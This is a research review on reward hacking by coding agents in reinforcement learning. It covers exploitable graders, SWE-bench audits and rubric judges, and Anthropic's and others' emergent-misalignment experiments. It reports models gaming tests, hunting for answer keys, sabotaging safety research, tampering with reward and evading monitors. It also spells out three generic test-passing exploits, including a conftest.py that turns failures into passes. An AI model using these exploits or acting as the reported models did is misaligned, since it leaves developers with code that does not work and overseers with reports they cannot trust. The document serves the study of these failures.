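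A later test in the same study is closer to Xiaomi's situation. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour on each task in a scientific computing benchmark and told it to try at least three kinds of attack. It found no successful attack on any of the 61 tasks that finished. Rajan then corrupted correct outputs in known ways and ran them through the graders. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations of the solutions were missing. The agent had finished four of the five tasks that used these faulty graders without finding a successful attack.

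Training also gives an agent more attempts to find a shortcut than most audits can. If an agent finds a shortcut in 1% of its attempts, four trial attempts would miss it 96% of the time. But if 100 tasks share the weakness, one training pass with 16 rollouts per task would find it about 16 times, and each success would make the next more likely. Xiaomi's continuing audits are therefore at least as important as the search it did before training.

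Hardening still helps. Rajan cites a project in which one agent attacked graders and another repaired them, which cut Claude Opus 5's success in attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. A similar audit of 1,968 command-line tasks found that agents could exploit 323 of them (16%), and its team released the exploits as Terminal Wrench, a dataset that other developers can use to test their defences. But repairs can miss many exploits. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found exploits in 23.

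Agents also won't necessarily exploit a task that can be exploited. Rajan examined what they do when nobody asks them to attack, using 873 patches from a public training set that had passed their tests. Reviewing models classified 60 of them (6.9%) as wrong fixes. One patch recognised the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed security checks from a login service. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 0.9% among 1,344 passing patches from the DeepSWE benchmark's leaderboard. No human labelled these cases, and the first rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviewed the patches.

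The reviewers are a weak point in Xiaomi's method as well. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, a judging model declared seven of eight tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. In the project by Zhang and colleagues, a model grading office tasks gave full marks to an attempt in which the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls. Copied answers are probably easier for auditors to catch, because the record of the attempt shows the agent opening the file, though this is harder if the agent found the answer by accident during a broad search and never mentioned it.

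Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, claims in the title of a post that two-thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If it means the environments Xiaomi screened, the hack agent missed many leaks. But Xiaomi and Vals AI could both be right if Vals AI examined other tasks or defined a leak more broadly.

It is less certain how much the remaining gaps harm the trained model. Rajan mentions a preregistered experiment with short programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. Liu and colleagues found larger effects in full software projects when they strengthened the tests for Arctic-SWE. Loose tests might matter more in long tasks, where the agent has more ways to go wrong, but the two experiments differ too much to settle this.

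### Searching where there is nothing to find

A clean environment stops the agent from finding the answer, but the agent may still look for it. Gui tested this by running nine models three times on each of 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models solved only some of the time. The container had no network connection, later history or leftover source code, and the agents could read files but not change them.

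Gui sorted the agents' searches into three levels: looking for later commits or trying to reach the public fix online, digging through Git's raw storage, and searching the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model tried such a search. The other two tasks were simple ones, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

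The table covers the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks and counts a task if Gui recorded a forbidden search in any of the three runs. It excludes routine package queries on one build problem, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 |
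| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

In one run on a Linux task, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched the history, Git's storage, the network and the file system before giving up and writing its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug it was working on and tried to download their version. After checking that the connection was down, it worked out a solution from the code.

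MiMo-V2.6-Flash's four tasks are consistent with Xiaomi's figure of less than 2%, because Gui chose difficult tasks and included failed attempts to find the answer, whereas Xiaomi counted only rollouts with confirmed cheating across a wide mix of tasks. But the comparison suggests a gap in the defence. Xiaomi's grader cancels the reward only if the solution depended on an outside answer. An agent that searches for the answer, finds nothing and then fixes the bug honestly earns the full reward, and the training update reinforces the search along with everything else in the rollout. To discourage searching, the grader would have to penalise failed searches too.

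Gui thinks the behaviour is a shortcut that models learned in leaky training environments. That fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, but Gui didn't compare any model before and after RL, so this explanation is untested. Some of the searches may have been ordinary work, since a kernel programmer has reasons to look at installed libraries. The agents also couldn't edit the code, so they may have looked elsewhere for information they would normally get by trying things out. But Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 Code worked under the same restrictions without these searches, so the restrictions alone don't explain the behaviour.

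### Are models cheating less?

Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed about training environments said that models cheat less than they did a year earlier. These interviewees see many rollouts, so their impression is some evidence of a decline. Claude's result in Gui's test also suggests one, since earlier Claude models were known for reading future commits on SWE-bench.

The same Claude model looks worse in Cursor's study of cheating on coding benchmarks. Cursor had an auditing model read 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts without telling the auditor which had passed. Gui summarizes the study as finding that most of one frontier model's successful solutions came from recovering the known fix. That is consistent with the 14-point fall in Opus 4.8's score after Cursor sealed the repositories. A model can therefore seem honest on one set of tasks and look up answers on another, depending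 on what it can access and how the instructions describe the job.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists further cases from the same year. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its task attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Anthropic found 18 runs in which the same model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answer key, succeeding in two. MIRI campaigns against the development of superhuman AI and has chosen striking examples. A list of cases also can't show whether the overall rate of reward hacking is rising or falling.

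In Gui's table, MiniMax's newer model made attempts on as many tasks as its older one, and Kimi K3 made them on four tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code made none. This is weak evidence because the models in each pair differ in more than age, but it gives no sign of a general decline. The interviewees may be seeing fewer successful cheats because suppliers have removed the easy leaks. To find out whether the tendency to cheat has weakened, someone would have to run old and new models on the same tasks, with the same opportunities and the same auditor.

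The agents' tendency to search for the answer matters more to users than how often those searches succeed in a sealed container, because nobody has cleaned the users' computers in the same way. Gui points out that on a developer's own machine, the same searches would reach the home directory, other projects and stored passwords.

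## SWE-bench: code that passes the tests and code a maintainer would accept

An agent that copies a fix passes the tests, but tests can also give the wrong result for agents that write their own fix. The best evidence of how often this second problem occurs comes from SWE-bench, whose format most training tasks follow. The best score on the original benchmark was 1.96% in October 2023, and the best score on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI created Verified and later recommended Pro, but withdrew its support for both during 2026.

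### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out bad problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this screening missed many bad problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 Verified problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 82 of them (59.4%).

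In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue is a request for Pylint, a program that checks Python code, to show type hints in the diagrams it draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears in the human fix but not in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, a pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

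The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. The 362 problems OpenAI didn't audit can't have impossibly strict tests, since o3 solved them consistently, but their tests could be too lenient. A test that accepts almost anything produces a high pass rate, and the audit excluded problems with high pass rates. Rajan's successful attacks on Verified tasks suggest that lenient tests are common there.

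OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that is missing from the task description, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so we can't adjust their scores for it. Memory matters most where the tests are too strict, because a model that understands the bug still fails unless it also remembers details such as the required name.

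OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, announced the same change for its public dashboard in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI retracted its advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken overall.

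Some of these tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers most often labeled tasks as having tests that cover too little of the requested feature, and they applied this label to 9.4% of the benchmark. If we set those tasks aside, about 25% have faults that should block a correct solution, so a model working only from the description should be able to pass about 75%. The best score was five points higher. Models may have guessed some of the missing requirements, or they may have remembered or found them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

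The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, in which one person judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is roughly in line with the 25%.

### What maintainers thought of passing patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looks at code that passes the tests, whereas OpenAI's audits mostly concern good code that fails them. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models were released between mid-2024 and September 2025, so even the newest is more than a year old.

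METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted it or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewers. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

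After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

The maintainers rejected patches that were badly written (for instance, too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions), broke code elsewhere in the project, or didn't properly fix the reported bug. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, though maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests but didn't work. On many tasks where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.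 GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models on quality.

METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. However, METR also favoured the agents by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests. Newer models may do better. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model of each period.

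METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected valid patches on only one of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a test can be too strict without having rejected a good patch. If the problem is hard, the agent's fix may have been wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random.

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. Twenty-eight of the merged fixes came with tests, but in 17 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown an improvement.

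### Three errors when the tests are the reward

Tests can reject correct code, accept incorrect code, and fail to measure differences in quality. The first two errors partly cancel out in a leaderboard score, but not in training, because each changes the model's behaviour differently.

Suppose four of eight rollouts on the Pylint problem fix the bug, but only one names its new function `get_annotation`. With GRPO, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. The other three correct rollouts get −0.38, the same as the four that failed to fix the bug. The update discourages three good repairs and encourages whatever produced the name, possibly a memory of the project's later code. If no rollout uses the name, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

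When tests accept wrong answers, training makes shortcuts more common. Snowflake found many such tests when it audited tasks for Arctic-SWE.

If the tests don't measure quality, training favours whichever style of patch passes most often, and that may be the worse style. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes agents that passed by suppressing errors broadly instead of fixing their cause. In one compiler project, the agent removed an interface that the specification required, and the tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the resulting error. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. But catching every error is often easier than finding the one that matters, and a reward based only on tests gives the agent no incentive to find it. When all eight rollouts pass, they receive the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for favouring a clean patch over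 a messy one.

Adding tests can catch more wrong answers, but each new test may also require something that a correct solution doesn't need. Loosening the tests reduces that risk but can let more wrong answers through. Neither change helps much with code quality, so several teams have tried graders that read the code as well as run it.

### SWE-RM: a model that scores the whole attempt

In *SWE-RM* (2025), Shum, Hui and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba trained a model to read a complete rollout and answer yes or no to whether the patch would pass. The score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers.

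The reward adds this score to the test result. A passing rollout gets 1 plus its score, a failing one gets only its score, and an unfinished one gets its score minus 0.5. For example, two passing patches might receive 1.9 and 1.6, and a failing one 0.7. A failing patch still can't receive more than a passing one, but the agent now learns something from groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. A good patch that an overly strict test rejects can also receive more than a bad one.

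With the combined reward, the trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when the reward used only tests. That difference is 15 of the 500 problems, which would be weak evidence by itself, but the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
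|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated model only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The danger in the last row is that a scoring model can be good at picking the best attempt but still fail as a reward in RL. Developers often judge a scoring model by letting it choose the best of many attempts. Shum and colleagues compared two models that were almost equally good at this, raising the success rate by 4.7% and 4.5%. When used as rewards in RL, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. To choose well, a scoring model only has to rank one correct attempt first. In RL, every score affects the weights of the model being trained, so the scoring model must also separate good attempts from bad ones further down the list.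 Its scores must be calibrated too, meaning that about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 should be correct.

SWE-RM does less to address the three errors than its results might suggest. Shum and colleagues labelled its training examples by running tests, so it can learn to repeat the tests' mistakes, rejecting good patches and accepting bad ones. It also predicts whether code will pass the tests, not whether a maintainer would accept it.

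### A checklist for each bug

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model judges whether a patch meets each one. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores the project before writing the rubric, so that the criteria fit the code. The four categories of criteria cover the scope of the edit, the requirements in the issue, damage such as weakened tests, and behaviour when the program runs. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and a patch's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

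A hypothetical rubric for the Pylint problem gives 3 points for showing the type from a hint, 3 for handling a default value of `None`, 2 for leaving other diagrams unchanged, and 1 for keeping the edit small. A patch that meets every criterion except the third scores 7/9, or 0.78. No criterion requires the name `get_annotation`, so the patch can use any name.

The team, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics to choose among 16 patches per problem from the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Choosing at random solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing by rubric solved 54.2%, and choosing perfectly would have solved 65.6%. The best alternative, a model that judged each patch without a rubric, reached 50.2%. The team then studied patches that passed the tests but got low rubric scores. GPT-5 classified 54% of the reasons for the low scores as useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause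 or an unusual case. The other 46% were not useful, in some cases because the rubric required one particular way of fixing the bug. Rubrics can therefore give correct patches low scores, and the team found that human fixes sometimes lost points for editing the "wrong" place.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested a revised version on 7,291 patches from 15 systems. They told the rubric-writing agent to include only criteria that any correct solution could meet. The rubric ranked a passing patch above a failing one for the same problem about 83% of the time. A rubric cost about 25 cents, and judging a patch with it cost half a cent. But the judge reads the change without running it, so it sometimes missed faults that stopped the program from working at all. Gerek and colleagues work for Faros AI, a company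 with an interest in such measurements, though they checked the scores against public test results.

Both teams used rubrics to rank finished patches. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used them to select training examples. At each turn, their agent proposed several actions, and a judging model picked one using four general criteria, such as whether the action would yield useful information and avoid needless errors. The team kept a rollout only if its final patch also passed the tests, then trained a 36-billion-parameter model to imitate 500 such rollouts. The best version solved 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.6% when the team selected rollouts by tests alone. However, the judge could see the human fix, so it may have steered the agent towards the answer as well as better habits. The team left full RL with these rubrics for later work.

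In RL, developers can keep the tests as a first requirement. Masud and colleagues describe a method, Posterior-GRPO, that adds a reward for quality only if the code passes. Xiaomi's grader for MiMo-V2.6 similarly ranked the passing solutions.

### How to game a checklist

An agent rewarded by a rubric can learn to satisfy its judge instead of doing better work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in medicine and science, not in coding. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

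The most common error was marking a criterion as met when only part of it was. In code, a judge might mark "handles empty input and reports the error" as met when the patch handles empty input but doesn't report the error. A test for the error message would catch this, and splitting the criterion in two would help.

A better judge doesn't help with qualities the rubric leaves out. Even when a model was trained with the strong judge, models judging with the rubric ranked its answers above those from before training, while models judging without the rubric ranked them below. The answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, concise and relevant. A coding agent could similarly add options, checks and comments to meet more criteria, and end up producing the kind of long-winded patch that METR's maintainers rejected.

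One proposed defence, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. Removing 30–50% worked best, and raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a research one. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faults in the rubrics before training. Neither method removes the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers and for answers in which the model claims to be correct. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats these biases as a separate part of the reward that training can increase.

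For coding agents, this creates a conflict over what the judge should read. Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judge only the final patch, because earlier research had found that an agent's reasoning could sway the verdict. Xiaomi and Poolside want graders to read the whole attempt because copying shows up there. A grader that reads everything is more likely to catch a copied fix, but it also reads the agent's claims about how well it did. Still requiring patches to pass the tests limits this risk, because a confident comment can't make a failing test pass. But among the patches that pass, the judge's preferences determine which ones the model learns from.

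## Anthropic's experiment: cheating on coding tasks and what else the model learned

When a grader accepts a cheat, training makes cheating on similar tasks more likely. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that such training can also lead to other harmful behavior. Their paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then also hid harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, without being trained to do any of those things.

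Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described this earlier in 2025, after training models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. Betley's team supplied the bad examples, whereas in the Anthropic experiment the model produced its own during RL and a faulty grader rewarded them, as could happen in any laboratory's training.

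### Three exploits that work on any task

Before RL began, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a pretrained Claude model how to fool the test software. In one version of the experiment, they trained it on machine-written articles and blog posts (synthetic documents) that described the exploits. In the other, they described the exploits in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before its task. They then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited.

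Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and list its three exploits:

- The program exits with the code for success before the tests have checked anything.
- The program returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.
- The agent adds a configuration file, `conftest.py`, which the test software loads automatically and which changes failures into passes.

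All three work whatever the problem is, so a model that has learned one of them never needs to read the task.

Supplying this knowledge makes the experiment less natural than its title suggests. RL can only reinforce what a model tries, and Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the exploits without help. Golechha and colleagues still consider the set-up realistic because documents about reward hacking could easily get into a model's pretraining text, and may already have.

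### What changed when the cheating took hold

Anthropic tested the model throughout training on situations unrelated to the exploits. The model's misalignment scores rose sharply when it learned to cheat. When simply asked about its goals, the final model reasoned about harmful goals and how to conceal them in about half of its answers. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

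In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same timing in a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it for only 24 steps on 103 problems adapted from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in which the tests contradict the instructions. An honest solution must fail these tests, so a pass is evidence of cheating. The system prompt described two exploits.

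In one of their misalignment tests, Monitor Disruption, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it receives information it could use for blackmail to stop the project. In another, Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can invent a violation. An automated auditor also held conversations based on 101 scenarios, and a judging model scored the conversations on eight kinds of misconduct.

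By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. Their combined misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs, and the scores rose after the cheating began. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise. Models trained on the same tasks with the exploits closed also scored lower, so RL on coding problems doesn't seem to cause the rise by itself.

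### Safety training repaired the conversations

Anthropic then gave the misaligned model ordinary safety training, in which the reward depends on ratings of its answers in conversation. Particle News' *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment* reports that the model behaved better in chats afterwards but remained misaligned in agentic and coding tasks.

This is probably because the training consisted of chats. A question such as "What are your goals?" resembles those chats, so the improvement carries over. An agent with a code repository, a set of tools and an assignment is in a very different situation, and few of the training updates made misconduct there less likely. A developer who then tests the model mainly by talking to it will think the problem has gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment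 behind contextual triggers. Yudelson and Ivanov list more diverse safety training among the measures that worked for Anthropic, which suggests that the range of situations matters more than the amount of training.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar limit when they directly tried to stop cheating. They devoted about a quarter of each RL step to questions about following a written set of rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. The questions were single exchanges in text, while the agent earned its other rewards in exploitable coding environments, where it cheated as much as before.

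### Permission to cheat

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that training changes the kind of character the model imitates. In the text a language model learns from, people and machines that cheat often lie and cause harm as well. When training reinforces behaviour that the model associates with such characters, it may make the model act like them in general. Golechha and colleagues summarise this as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

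If that is right, it should matter whether cheating counts as forbidden when the model does it. Inoculation prompting tests this by adding a line to the system prompt during RL saying the behaviour is allowed, while keeping the tasks, exploits and rewards the same. One of the prompts that Jose and Stastny used ends with "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

Inoculation reduced final misalignment by roughly 75–90% in Anthropic's experiment, according to Particle News, though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases. In the Llama experiment, inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. This strongly supports the explanation, because only the meaning of the cheating had changed. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses the method when training Claude.

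Inoculation doesn't teach the model to program honestly, though. *Steering RL Training* reports that once the permission was removed, some Qwen3-4B runs rarely cheated, while others had learned to cheat almost completely. The prompt that protected best against cheating also reduced coding performance the most. Jose and Stastny observed that permission can also make a model learn exploits faster, as did Golechha and colleagues. A laboratory that wants working code therefore still has to fix its environments, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2.6.

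Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after RL it was more misaligned than the model trained without the documents. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, all higher than any of the five earlier runs. If the documents made no difference, the probability of this would be 0.008, since it is one of 126 equally likely ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five.

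The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of replacing it. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Llama had no strong association between the two beforehand, and after it read the documents, learning to cheat through RL made its moral reasoning more consequentialist. The attempt to override the older association failed, but the documents came to only about 200 million tokens, far less than pretraining, and a larger set might have done better. Even so, a model's stated opinion of cheating did not reliably predict how training on cheating would change it.

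### Open models that cheat and change less

Golechha and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's result depended on its private models and training methods. They taught the same three exploits to open models from two families, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Cheating was easy to produce in most settings, but broad misalignment was not. The table gives results for models that learned to cheat.

| Model | Source of the exploits | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
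|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | System prompt | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | System prompt | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | System prompt | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, two runs | Documents | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% |
| Olmo 32B, two runs | Documents | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% |

Rates on two sets of general questions were much lower, mostly between 1% and 8%. Some of the misalignment had other causes. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any RL, and a 7B comparison model trained with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

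Inoculation brought no clear benefit here. The team trained Olmo 7B with six prompts, and the highest rates on both tests in the table came from inoculated runs. But there was little misalignment to remove, and the training penalized the model for moving too far from the original. The team later found that this penalty may reduce the effect. The penalty also seemed to make models cheat while their written reasoning described an honest solution, which would be a problem for any laboratory that relies on reading that reasoning.

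Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B by RL on a varied set of exploitable coding environments, this time without supplying any documents or hints. Both models found exploits on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On tasks designed to have no universal exploit, it replaced the computer's command interpreter with a dummy program that always reported success.

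The cheating partly carried over to new environments, but almost nothing else changed. Both models scored about zero on Anthropic's tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation, telling the model partway through training that cheating was terrible and unsafe. The reward fell briefly and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the warning. This suggests that breaking a known prohibition isn't enough to make a model see itself as bad, although a model that ignores a prompt may not learn anything from disobeying it.

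### How much depends on telling the model?

The supplied knowledge may have caused the misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov consider it possible that documents or prompts turn "reward hacking" into a single named trait with bad associations, whereas a model that discovers exploits one at a time may just acquire a collection of tricks. But in GPT-OSS 120B, misalignment rose only minimally when Golechha and colleagues described the exploits in the prompt.

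The choice of model may therefore matter more. GPT-OSS and Kimi did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate insecure code. RL may be different because the model learns from its own behaviour, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models have a weaker identity. A model without a stable character would be less likely to generalise from one bad act to all its behaviour. One test did not support this idea: when Khursheed and colleagues trained a character into GPT-OSS 20B before RL, learning to cheat still didn't make it severely misaligned. Other failures to produce the effect may be unpublished. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several private attempts through RL failed, though there is no way to check this.

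The choice of tasks is just as important. Anthropic selected environments it knew were exploitable, and its model ended up cheating nearly all the time. None of these experiments shows how much misalignment, if any, would follow from as little cheating as Xiaomi confirmed in the final training of MiMo-V2.6. However, Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that if even 1% of the examples a model imitates contain cheating, the behaviour can return and grow during later RL.

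### An Opus-sized model on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic returned to the question in August 2026 with a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model, which they call Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring.

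The model did these things when a reward was at stake and otherwise remained aligned. The team found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. By contrast, the model in 2025 sabotaged research and reasoned about harmful goals in answer to simple questions. The new result is closer to what Yudelson and Ivanov saw, but this model was far more capable and kept up long sequences of harmful actions to succeed.

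People who use coding agents can take only limited comfort from this misalignment being narrower, because the bad behaviour appeared when the model had a task to complete, and coding agents usually have one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into real systems during an evaluation.

### Training a character first

Khursheed and colleagues used GPT-OSS 20B to test whether a model with firm principles would resist a bad reward. They wrote constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave, with rules on honesty, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They taught the model these rules through synthetic documents, example answers, and RL with a judging model. Then they trained it in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's exploitable environments.

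Without character training, the cheating rate on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, but they kept some of the effect of that training on text tasks unlike the coding environments. On those text tasks, they cheated about half as often as the original model, even after RL. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero for all the models, so Anthropic's 2025 result again failed to reproduce in GPT-OSS.

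On impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks, three monitoring models also detected a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheats, apparently because those cheats occurred on tasks where cheating is harder to recognise.

In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. The character-trained models still had their rules, but had learned to find reasons not to follow them. Including reasons for the rules in the constitution made little difference.

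### Two different results with Qwen 3

Models don't always learn to cheat in the first place. *Investigating reward hacking*, from EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models, describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group used RL to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

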